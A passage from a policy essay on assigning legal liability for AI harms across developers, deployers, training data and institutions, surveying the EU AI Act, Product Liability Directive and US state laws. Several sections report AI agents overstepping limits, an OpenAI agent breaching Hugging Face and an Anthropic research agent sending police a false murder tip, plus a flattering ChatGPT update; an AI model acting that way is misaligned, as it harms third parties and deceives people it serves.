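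Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in 1972 by looking for the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of preventing them, and to act on the result. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that with AI this is often not the party who seems able to prevent the harm. A doctor, driver or loan officer appears to be the cheapest cost avoider because they could have overruled the system, but they have little control over how it works. Segal would put liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor". Courts could identify this party by looking at who controls the training data, the model's design and the monitoring, and who can see risks across a whole population.

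These signs do not always point to the same party. A developer controls the design of the benefits model, but the agency knows which payments stopped and which claimants won their appeals. A developer may also not know what its own system has done. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites a report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, another AI company. When each party has only part of the necessary information, a duty to share it may be more useful than a larger penalty for either side.

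### How far a repair spreads

One change to a model can protect everyone who uses it. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* points out that a company can make a design safer once, while its users would have to be careful every time. If a million people each spent a minute checking an AI-written summary, the checking would take almost 17,000 hours in total. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

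*Principles for product liability with application to AI* reaches the opposite conclusion about deliberate misuse. Someone who plans to have a chatbot write a fake report can easily avoid the harm by not doing so, while the developer would have to anticipate an opponent who keeps changing tactics. This is a good argument for holding the user liable, but a weaker one for leaving the developer without any duty, because some users cannot pay for the damage they do and some will never be caught.

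A developer's mistakes can spread to all its users, just as its repairs can. An agency that drops its checks harms only its own claimants, whereas the overly flattering update to ChatGPT in April 2025 reached users everywhere. If a rule forces every developer to make the same change, an error in the rule can spread too, so it makes sense to try the change on some customers first.

### Where the harm goes next

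A remedy can also move harm elsewhere. Suppose the agencies staff the new human checks by taking people off other claims, which causes 0.3 additional wrongly stopped payments per 1,000. The net benefit of the deployment rule then falls from 1.35 to 1.05, and the model rule, at 1.1, is slightly better again.

Greenland's main objection to calculations that simply delete a disease or a cause of death is that they ignore the other effects of whatever removes it. A heavy smoker who had avoided lung cancer by never smoking would also have had a lower risk of heart disease. If a new drug had cured the cancer instead, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards. A regulator therefore has to compare all the effects of each rule, including missed fraud, delays to honest claims and errors made by whatever replaces the model.

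Companies may respond to a rule by dividing the work between them differently. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that making AI companies liable for all the harm their models cause could discourage them from releasing models openly and push them into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to do the customers' work itself. That might make responsibility clearer, but it would leave fewer independent organisations to notice a fault.

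### Who can pay?

A duty to compensate is worth little if the party that owes it cannot pay. The chatbot company Character.AI is a recent example. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges in a lawsuit that the company designed, built, marketed and distributed its chatbot, which would make it both developer and deployer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families have sued the company, claiming that their teenage children harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its app.

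The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The article reports that the company also blamed high development costs, so the bankruptcy can't be attributed to lawsuits alone. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one buyer has bid over $32 million for the platform, including its models, and Disney has bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

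Even if the sales go through, the proceeds will only roughly equal the reported debts, and injured users may have to compete with other creditors for the money. Some of the families have also sued a richer defendant, Google. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that in January both companies agreed in principle to settle several cases.

The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a company with assets of $50 million has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $20 million is well worth it for society. But the company can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is $5 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

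Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, because insurers have reason to charge careless companies more. But insurers may also be unable to pay for very large harms. Chen et al. study liability for AI products mathematically and conclude that it cannot achieve the best outcome when developers could do research aimed at reducing extreme risks. Regulation that limits those risks directly can do better.

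Ability to pay is a better reason for choosing who compensates victims than for choosing who has to prevent harm. Fining a rich company that had no control over an accident does not make the next one less likely. Fining a public agency can also be pointless, because taxpayers pay the fine and the smaller budget may hurt claimants. An order to restore human checks would help claimants more.

### Binding developers

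Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had taken reasonable care. The law already applies this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities remain dangerous even when done carefully. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category. Porcaro agrees, and Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, adds that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

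Their argument is strongest when a developer's own system does the damage. The breach at Hugging Face involved an OpenAI agent, so duties on OpenAI's customers would not have prevented it. Their argument is also strong when every customer receives the same fault, such as the hospital score's use of cost as a measure of illness. Each hospital could correct for that, but thousands would have to do so separately.

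Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rather rely mainly on negligence, which makes a developer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Widely useful models benefit people who never pay the developer, and a developer that has to pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may do too little useful work. He would make negligence easier to prove when a model did something that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

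He also notes that both kinds of liability can discourage developers from investigating their models for dangers or publishing what they find, because victims may later use that evidence in court. This is serious because society depends on developers to discover many of these risks.

Ramakrishnan proposes regulating developers before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that they investigate and reduce the risks. His objection therefore concerns the form of the duty and leaves the case for binding developers largely intact. A company that has to run a test cannot protect itself by choosing not to look for problems. For example, the developer of the benefits model could be required to measure error rates for each group of claimants before selling it, and to give the results to every agency.

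### Binding deployers

The main argument for regulating deployers is that a model's danger depends on its use. A language model's small mistake may be harmless in grammar checking but could be fatal in medical screening. The developer of a general model cannot foresee every use, and a rule strict enough for hospitals would be needlessly expensive for everyone else. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) add in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that AI systems are not fully autonomous, so the people who operate them still need a reason to take care. Runquist makes a similar case about the leaders of health systems.

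A weak rule for deployers can make a system less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* with a mathematical model in which a developer builds a general system and a specialist adapts it for a particular market. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

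Invented numbers can illustrate the simplest version of their model. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the two parties split equally, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each party adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 2, and each party's profit is 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

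| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Deployer must reach 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Developer must add 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Developer must add 1.5 and deployer must reach 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

When the deployer has to reach 1.8, the developer can stop investing because it knows the deployer will make up the difference. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8 even though everyone obeys the rule. In this example, any standard between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, and a standard below 1.5 changes nothing.

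A deployer-only standard of 3 makes the product safer, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. Binding both parties achieves the same safety and leaves each better off than without regulation. Each was willing to invest more if it could be sure the other would too, and the two standards provide that assurance.

To address this objection in practice, a regulator should set a high standard for deployers or bind developers as well. It is unclear how often weak rules backfire in practice. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product and that both parties always comply. Claimants do not choose their benefits agency, so unsafe scores may cost the agency little revenue. Laufer and colleagues also treat safety work by the developer and the deployer as interchangeable, but improving the scores cannot give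 a claimant a person to talk to.

A deployer's duty should fall on the organisation and not just on the employee who uses the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. An official with two minutes per file cannot provide a useful check, whatever the penalty for approving a bad score, and only the agency can give that official more time.

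### Changing upstream conditions

Advocates of upstream change argue that rules aimed at particular actors leave the source of the harm in place. *Moving beyond individual choice in policies to reduce health inequalities* applies this argument to English health policy, concluding that programmes to change individual behaviour have not worked well and that governments should pay more attention to power, money and the places where people live. Krieger takes a similar approach in estimating how many deaths a higher minimum wage could prevent. For AI, equivalent measures would include quick appeals, adequate staffing and an end to savings targets that reward stopping payments wrongly.

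Unlike either repair at the benefits agencies, quick appeals can correct mistakes that had nothing to do with AI. Suppose all 3.5 wrongly stopped payments per 1,000 claims would normally stay stopped for more than a month. If quick appeals restored half of them within a month, they would prevent 1.75 lasting losses per 1,000 claims, compared with 1.35 for the deployment rule and 1.1 for the model rule. Quick appeals would also keep working after an agency replaced its software.

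The usual objection is that upstream change is slow and hard to define. Gottlieb et al. (2024) note, as Krieger did, that health researchers use "upstream" inconsistently. A regulator cannot inspect "market pressure" or fine "inequality". The failure of programmes aimed at individuals does not prove that broader ones would succeed. *Moving beyond individual choice in policies to reduce health inequalities* acknowledges that strong evidence about wider causes has not been enough to produce action.

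Advocates can meet much of this objection by proposing specific rules that someone could break, such as "restore the payment until an official has heard the appeal", instead of broad goals such as "reduce inequality". A legislature can also introduce such a rule in one region first and compare the results. Some upstream causes will remain out of reach, and claimants need the narrower protections in the meantime, because Parliament may take ten years to change how it funds an agency, while a developer can correct a score within a month.

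### Matching duties to harms

The choice of target depends heavily on how the harm arises.

| How the harm arises | Who should have the main duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer receives the same fault | Developer | A hospital score that predicts cost instead of illness |
| An AI agent escapes the control of the company that built it | Developer | The breach at Hugging Face |
| One organisation uses a system badly | Deployer | HMRC's decision to drop the check against payroll records |
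| The harm continues when the tool changes | Government or legislature | The pressure for savings behind Robodebt |
| A user deliberately causes harm | User, with a duty on the developer where safeguards are cheap | A fake report written with a chatbot |

Many harms fit more than one row. Several American senators already want both the makers and the users of advanced models to be liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law gives a general reason to bind more than one party. If several parties can each reduce a harm, any party without legal exposure will tend to invest too little in preventing it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises his work.

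How much a second duty adds depends on how well the first works. If every benefits model were sound, perfect human checks would prevent only 0.3 more harms per 1,000 claims. If the model rule reached half of the flawed claims, checks that reached 90 per cent would prevent another 0.81. A second duty is therefore most valuable when the first is unreliable, or when a single failure could do irreversible damage. It is least valuable when one party can remove nearly all of the risk cheaply and the regulator can easily verify this.

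Two duties can also weaken each other if they require the same work. A developer may test less because it expects the agency to check the scores, while the agency checks less because it has seen the developer's test results. The regulator can reduce this danger by giving them different tasks. It could require the developer to publish its error rates and correct known faults, and require the agency to investigate a random sample of claims and report wrongly stopped payments to the developer. The agency's sample would then show whether the developer's error rates were right.

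## How current laws divide the duties

On paper, the European Union's AI Act gives developers and deployers separate duties, most of which concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The benefits agency's model would normally count too, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

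### Providers and deployers

The provider of a high-risk system is usually its developer. It must make sure that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy and a design that lets people oversee the system.

*Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists the deployer's duties, which concern how a system is used. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must keep input data relevant and representative, as far as it controls the data, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system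 presents a risk even when used as instructed.

Enforcing these duties does not require calculating each party's share of a harm. A provider that sold inflated scores could be in breach even if every agency checked them, and so could an agency that skipped the checks, even if the scores were sound. This fits the component-cause model, in which each flaw is a full cause of any harm that would not have happened without both.

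The deployer's duties are weakest on staffing. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time for a review. An agency could appoint trained officials, give them the power to overrule the model and allow them two minutes to review each file. To object, a regulator would have to argue that two minutes falls short of the "necessary support" that the article requires.

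Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a claimant who first sees a lawyer in the seventh month could find that the best evidence about her score has been deleted.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that bought a general chatbot and used it to score benefit claims would be changing its purpose in this way.

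The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. Amendments from July 2026 specify that it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This is sensible, because the agency would otherwise be answerable for a model it had never been able to inspect.

The duty to help doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, and an agency that ignored that sentence would take on all of the provider's duties with no right to this help. That may be fair to the developer, which never agreed to the use, but it doesn't protect the claimants, who had no part in the contract.

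Suppliers of models and other components must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### What the Act asks of data

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* makes the quality of training data part of building a high-risk system, so the provider is responsible for it. The Act has no separate duty holder for training data. The data must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people the system will be used on, and contain as few mistakes and gaps as the provider can manage.

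The hospital risk score was biased even though the cost records behind it were accurate. Another part of Article 10 fits that case better, because it requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which would include the assumption that spending measures need. Providers must also look for bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a fraud model determines whom investigators visit and is later trained on what they find.

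Article 10 also requires providers to identify gaps in the data and how to address them. For a benefits model, that might mean investigating a random sample of claims, which only the agency can order. If the agency is the deployer but not the provider, its data duty covers the information it feeds into the running system, not the old records used to train it.

### The postponement

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits and hiring. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two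 dates for deployers.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were available, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators preferred fixed dates. In June, the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on how responsibility divides along the chain from supplier to deployer.

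Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. Someone who supports the duties could also object to the delay, because it leaves claimants without them for another 16 months.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, were not delayed. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* explains that companies building on a model can complain if its developer fails to comply. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks from a model's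 development, release or use, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says the Commission began asking developers about their safety practices roughly three weeks later. For now, the Act binds the developers of general models much more tightly than the organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. This difference results largely from delays to some of the standards, not from any finding by the Act's drafters about who causes more harm.

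### A defective product as a full cause

The EU's new Product Liability Directive concerns compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to cover older products.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or through the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A victim does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

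Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as by children or by users who lose concentration. So a developer whose chatbot attracts teenagers would find it hard to rely on terms of service that ban them.

If a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can claim from the maker of the component or the maker of the product. A hospital software company and the supplier of its model could both be liable for the same injury, and either could have to pay the full compensation (joint and several liability). The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A supplier that built a model to predict cost because its customer asked for one could use that defence.

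Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party also contributed to the harm. In the Key Largo case, Tesla was liable for only 33 per cent of the compensation. If the directive had applied and a court had found the car defective, the bystanders could have claimed all of it from Tesla. If the driver himself had been the victim, the court could have reduced or refused his compensation.

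In the benefits example, suppose the ten harms per 1,000 claims at the agency with both flaws were physical injuries. A sound model would have prevented eight of them. The developer's average share is five, but it would owe full compensation to all eight victims, because the missing human check does not reduce what it owes. It could then try to recover part of the money from the agency under national law, so the two organisations would divide responsibility between themselves after the victims had been paid.

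A deployer is outside the directive unless it becomes a manufacturer, for instance by selling the system under its own name or modifying it substantially. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if another company built the underlying model.

### Easier proof

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, such as a requirement to keep logs.

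The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. In the injury version of the benefits example, this presumption might cover all ten victims, including the two who would have been hurt anyway. The developer would then owe compensation to all ten unless it could show which two those were. It could try to show this by running all ten cases through a corrected model, so developers have a reason to keep old versions and good records.

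Another presumption helps the victim when a case is too complex to prove in the ordinary way, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She then has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is "likely", which the directive does not define as a numerical probability. This could make a large difference in countries whose courts normally demand near-certainty, but it may make little where courts already ask only whether something is more likely than not. In those courts, a victim with a relative risk of 1.7 and no other evidence might still lose.

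A defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has opted out of this defence. Developers of large models may well rely on this defence, because they often cannot predict what a model will do. But the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile the defence with that statement.

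### The losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give a right to compensation, which excludes many of the harms that scoring systems cause.

| Loss | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
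|---|---|
| An agency wrongly stops a benefit payment | Not for the lost money alone |
| The claimant develops a diagnosed depression as a result | Perhaps, if the score was unsafe and not merely inaccurate |
| A patient becomes sicker after a biased score denies them extra care | Yes, with proof of a defect and causation, but not for the discrimination itself |
| A teenager harms himself after a chatbot's replies | Perhaps, though the developer may argue that the replies are information |
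| An AI agent damages a company's servers | No, because only individuals can claim |

The chatbot case is uncertain because the directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's reply is information, like a page in a book. The victim's lawyer would answer that the product is the software that produced the reply, and that its design made such replies more likely. The victim's argument seems better because a book does not adapt its advice to the reader.

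The directive also gives people no claim against an AI agent's developer for lost money alone. ActuIA reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. European customers in the same position could still have rights under banking, contract or consumer law.

Free, open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. This protects victims and volunteer programmers, but the organisation that knows most about a defect may not be liable.

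### The liability law that Europe withdrew

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who have to prove that somebody was at fault. It would have covered deployers as well as developers, and could have covered purely financial losses and discrimination where national law allowed claims for them. Its main provision would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of a duty of care had led to the AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

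For instance, if an agency had neglected its duty to monitor the model, a claimant would have had to show that her score led to the loss of her payment, but not how better monitoring would have changed the score. The first is usually much easier to show.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over reviving it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a "big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

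The Product Liability Directive already covers software that physically injures people, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is not the best argument for a new law. The better argument concerns people who lose a job, a loan or a benefit, and deployers who are careless but are not manufacturers. Kokalari's reply does not address these cases. The AI Act provides for fines but gives victims no general right to compensation, and its main duties for deployers start only in December 2027. She is more convincing on timing, since it is hard to know what another law should add before courts have applied either the directive or the Act.

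Van Sparrentak also wants a liability act to cover testing and development. This would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

### American state laws

American states have put most of their new duties on the largest developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares their main terms.

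| State law | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers.

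These laws rest on the assumption that the worst harms begin with a few very capable models. California's law focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company whose fraud model wrongly stopped 3,500 payments a year would meet none of these thresholds. The laws also do little to divide responsibility for a harm after it has happened, although the incident reports could give courts and researchers better evidence.

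California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants therefore cannot shift a share of the liability to the AI itself, from which no court could collect damages. They can still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault.

Colorado's 2024 law covered deployers as well as developers, requiring both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers had to describe their training data, and deployers had to assess the system's impact and let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where feasible. Of the American laws discussed here, it came closest to setting separate duties for the model, the training data and deployment. But legislators postponed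 its start from February to June 2026, then turned to a narrower replacement based on notice, explanation and human review.

Deployers have duties in particular fields. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has made employers responsible if their use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect, and barred them from using postcodes as a proxy for race. Ordinary discrimination law applies elsewhere. These rules cover a biased decision whether the bias came from the model, its data or the employer's own settings, but the employer may have no practical way to find out which.

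### When the developer's own agents do the damage

Several incidents in 2026 did not fit the division between developer and deployer. In the best known, an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face. Kahn reports that an Anthropic research agent also tried to fill in visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Neither had much effect, but Anthropic did not inform the governments concerned until months later.

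In each of these cases, the company that trained the model also chose its task and ran it, so there was no customer to share the blame. The victims had not bought anything from the company or agreed to take part in its tests. Jahangir reports that the European Commission was looking into both companies' incidents, and that scientific advisers wanted closer oversight of models that developers use internally.

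The White House ordered leading AI companies to disclose known incidents at once and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn describes this as the closest the Trump administration had come to a binding demand on them. A duty to disclose is a reasonable first step, because victims cannot sue over intrusions they don't know about, and nobody can estimate how often agents cause them if developers keep incidents to themselves.

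The incidents also strengthened calls for strict liability. According to Law360, the senators whose proposal covers both makers and users want criminal as well as civil liability for misuse because they expect it to make companies work harder to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Stanciuc reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

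Strict liability works well for cases in which an AI agent has broken into a computer. Victims would still have to prove causation, but that is often fairly easy because the logs may show each step and only one company controlled the agent. In a lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, causation is the hardest question, and the plaintiff would still have to prove it under strict liability.

Besides the risks to open models and competition that Kahn describes, Altman's version would give developers a reason not to test whether a model can carry out an attack, or to test badly, because liability would depend on that ability. Independent testing could reduce this problem. The rule would also not help people harmed by models that cannot hack, such as the one that scores benefit claims.

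Criminal liability is harder to justify without fault. It normally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a developer may have had none of these when an agent did something unforeseen. Users are even less able to foresee it. An offence of ignoring a known danger or hiding an incident would be easier to defend, because it would punish a person's decision.

### Rules on upstream conditions

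Export controls on chips apply at an earlier stage than any of these laws, affecting who can train and run advanced models, whatever the models are for. An American rule that took effect in November 2026 extends licensing to advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The United States adopted these controls mainly for national security. They could delay some dangerous capabilities, but they would not affect the benefits agency, because a fraud model needs so little computing power.

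Public purchasing is a more promising way to address everyday harms, because governments are often the deployers. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is not listed in the EU's register. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. These conditions also affect developers, since an agency needs test results and documentation from its suppliers. But the memorandum applies only to federal agencies, and officials can grant waivers.

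The AI Act requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*). The assessment must also describe parts of the institution itself, namely human oversight, internal governance and complaint mechanisms, and the body must send the results to a regulator. An agency could satisfy much of this by accurately describing a slow appeals process, because Article 27 sets no deadline for hearing a complaint and does not require payments to continue in the meantime.

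People affected by a high-risk system's decision will have a right to an explanation from the deployer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* shows that the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. An explanation may also help establish causation by revealing whether a high score or an official's own judgement stopped a payment. However, it is not an appeal, and a claimant without a lawyer may be unable to use it.

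European data protection law permits some fully automated decisions with serious effects, but it requires safeguards for the people affected, usually including a chance to contest the result before a human being. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That puts a duty on the company that calculates the score, even though the lender refuses the loan.

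### Causes without a duty holder

The table shows where each rule places a duty. A dash means that the rule leaves that cause largely alone.

| Rule | Model | Training data | Deployer | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider | Provider | Oversight, input data, monitoring | Rights assessment by public bodies |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Developer | Developer publishes a summary | — | — |
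| Product Liability Directive (new products after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer and component maker | Only if it makes the product defective | Only if it becomes a manufacturer | — |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Largest developers | — | — | Whistleblower protection in California |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Developer | Developer describes it | Reasonable care and impact assessment | Appeals |
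| Senate liability proposal | Maker | — | User | — |
| American chip controls | Access to computing power | — | — | Conditions of the global market |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | Testing by agencies | — | Federal agencies | Appeals |

Every duty in the data column applies to the organisation that trained the model, not to whoever created the records. If investigators spent ten years concentrating on one group, the developer has to notice the resulting bias and correct for it, but the AI Act does not require the investigators to have worked differently. Discrimination law might, if a claimant could prove what they had done.

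The rules also leave a gap for small changes to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes such a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the guidelines nor the Act specifies who must ensure that a smaller change complies. Yet a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. The provider of a high-risk system is answerable for any modified model used in it, but many uses are not high-risk.

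The laws in the institution column provide for assessments and appeals, but none forbids an agency from setting the kind of savings target that drove Robodebt. A minister can set such a target, and a legislature can fund an agency on the assumption that the target will be met, without either becoming a provider or a deployer. Constitutional law, auditors, courts and elections are supposed to restrain them. In Australia, stopping the averaging of incomes took more than four years, a court challenge and a change of policy, and the royal commission came later.
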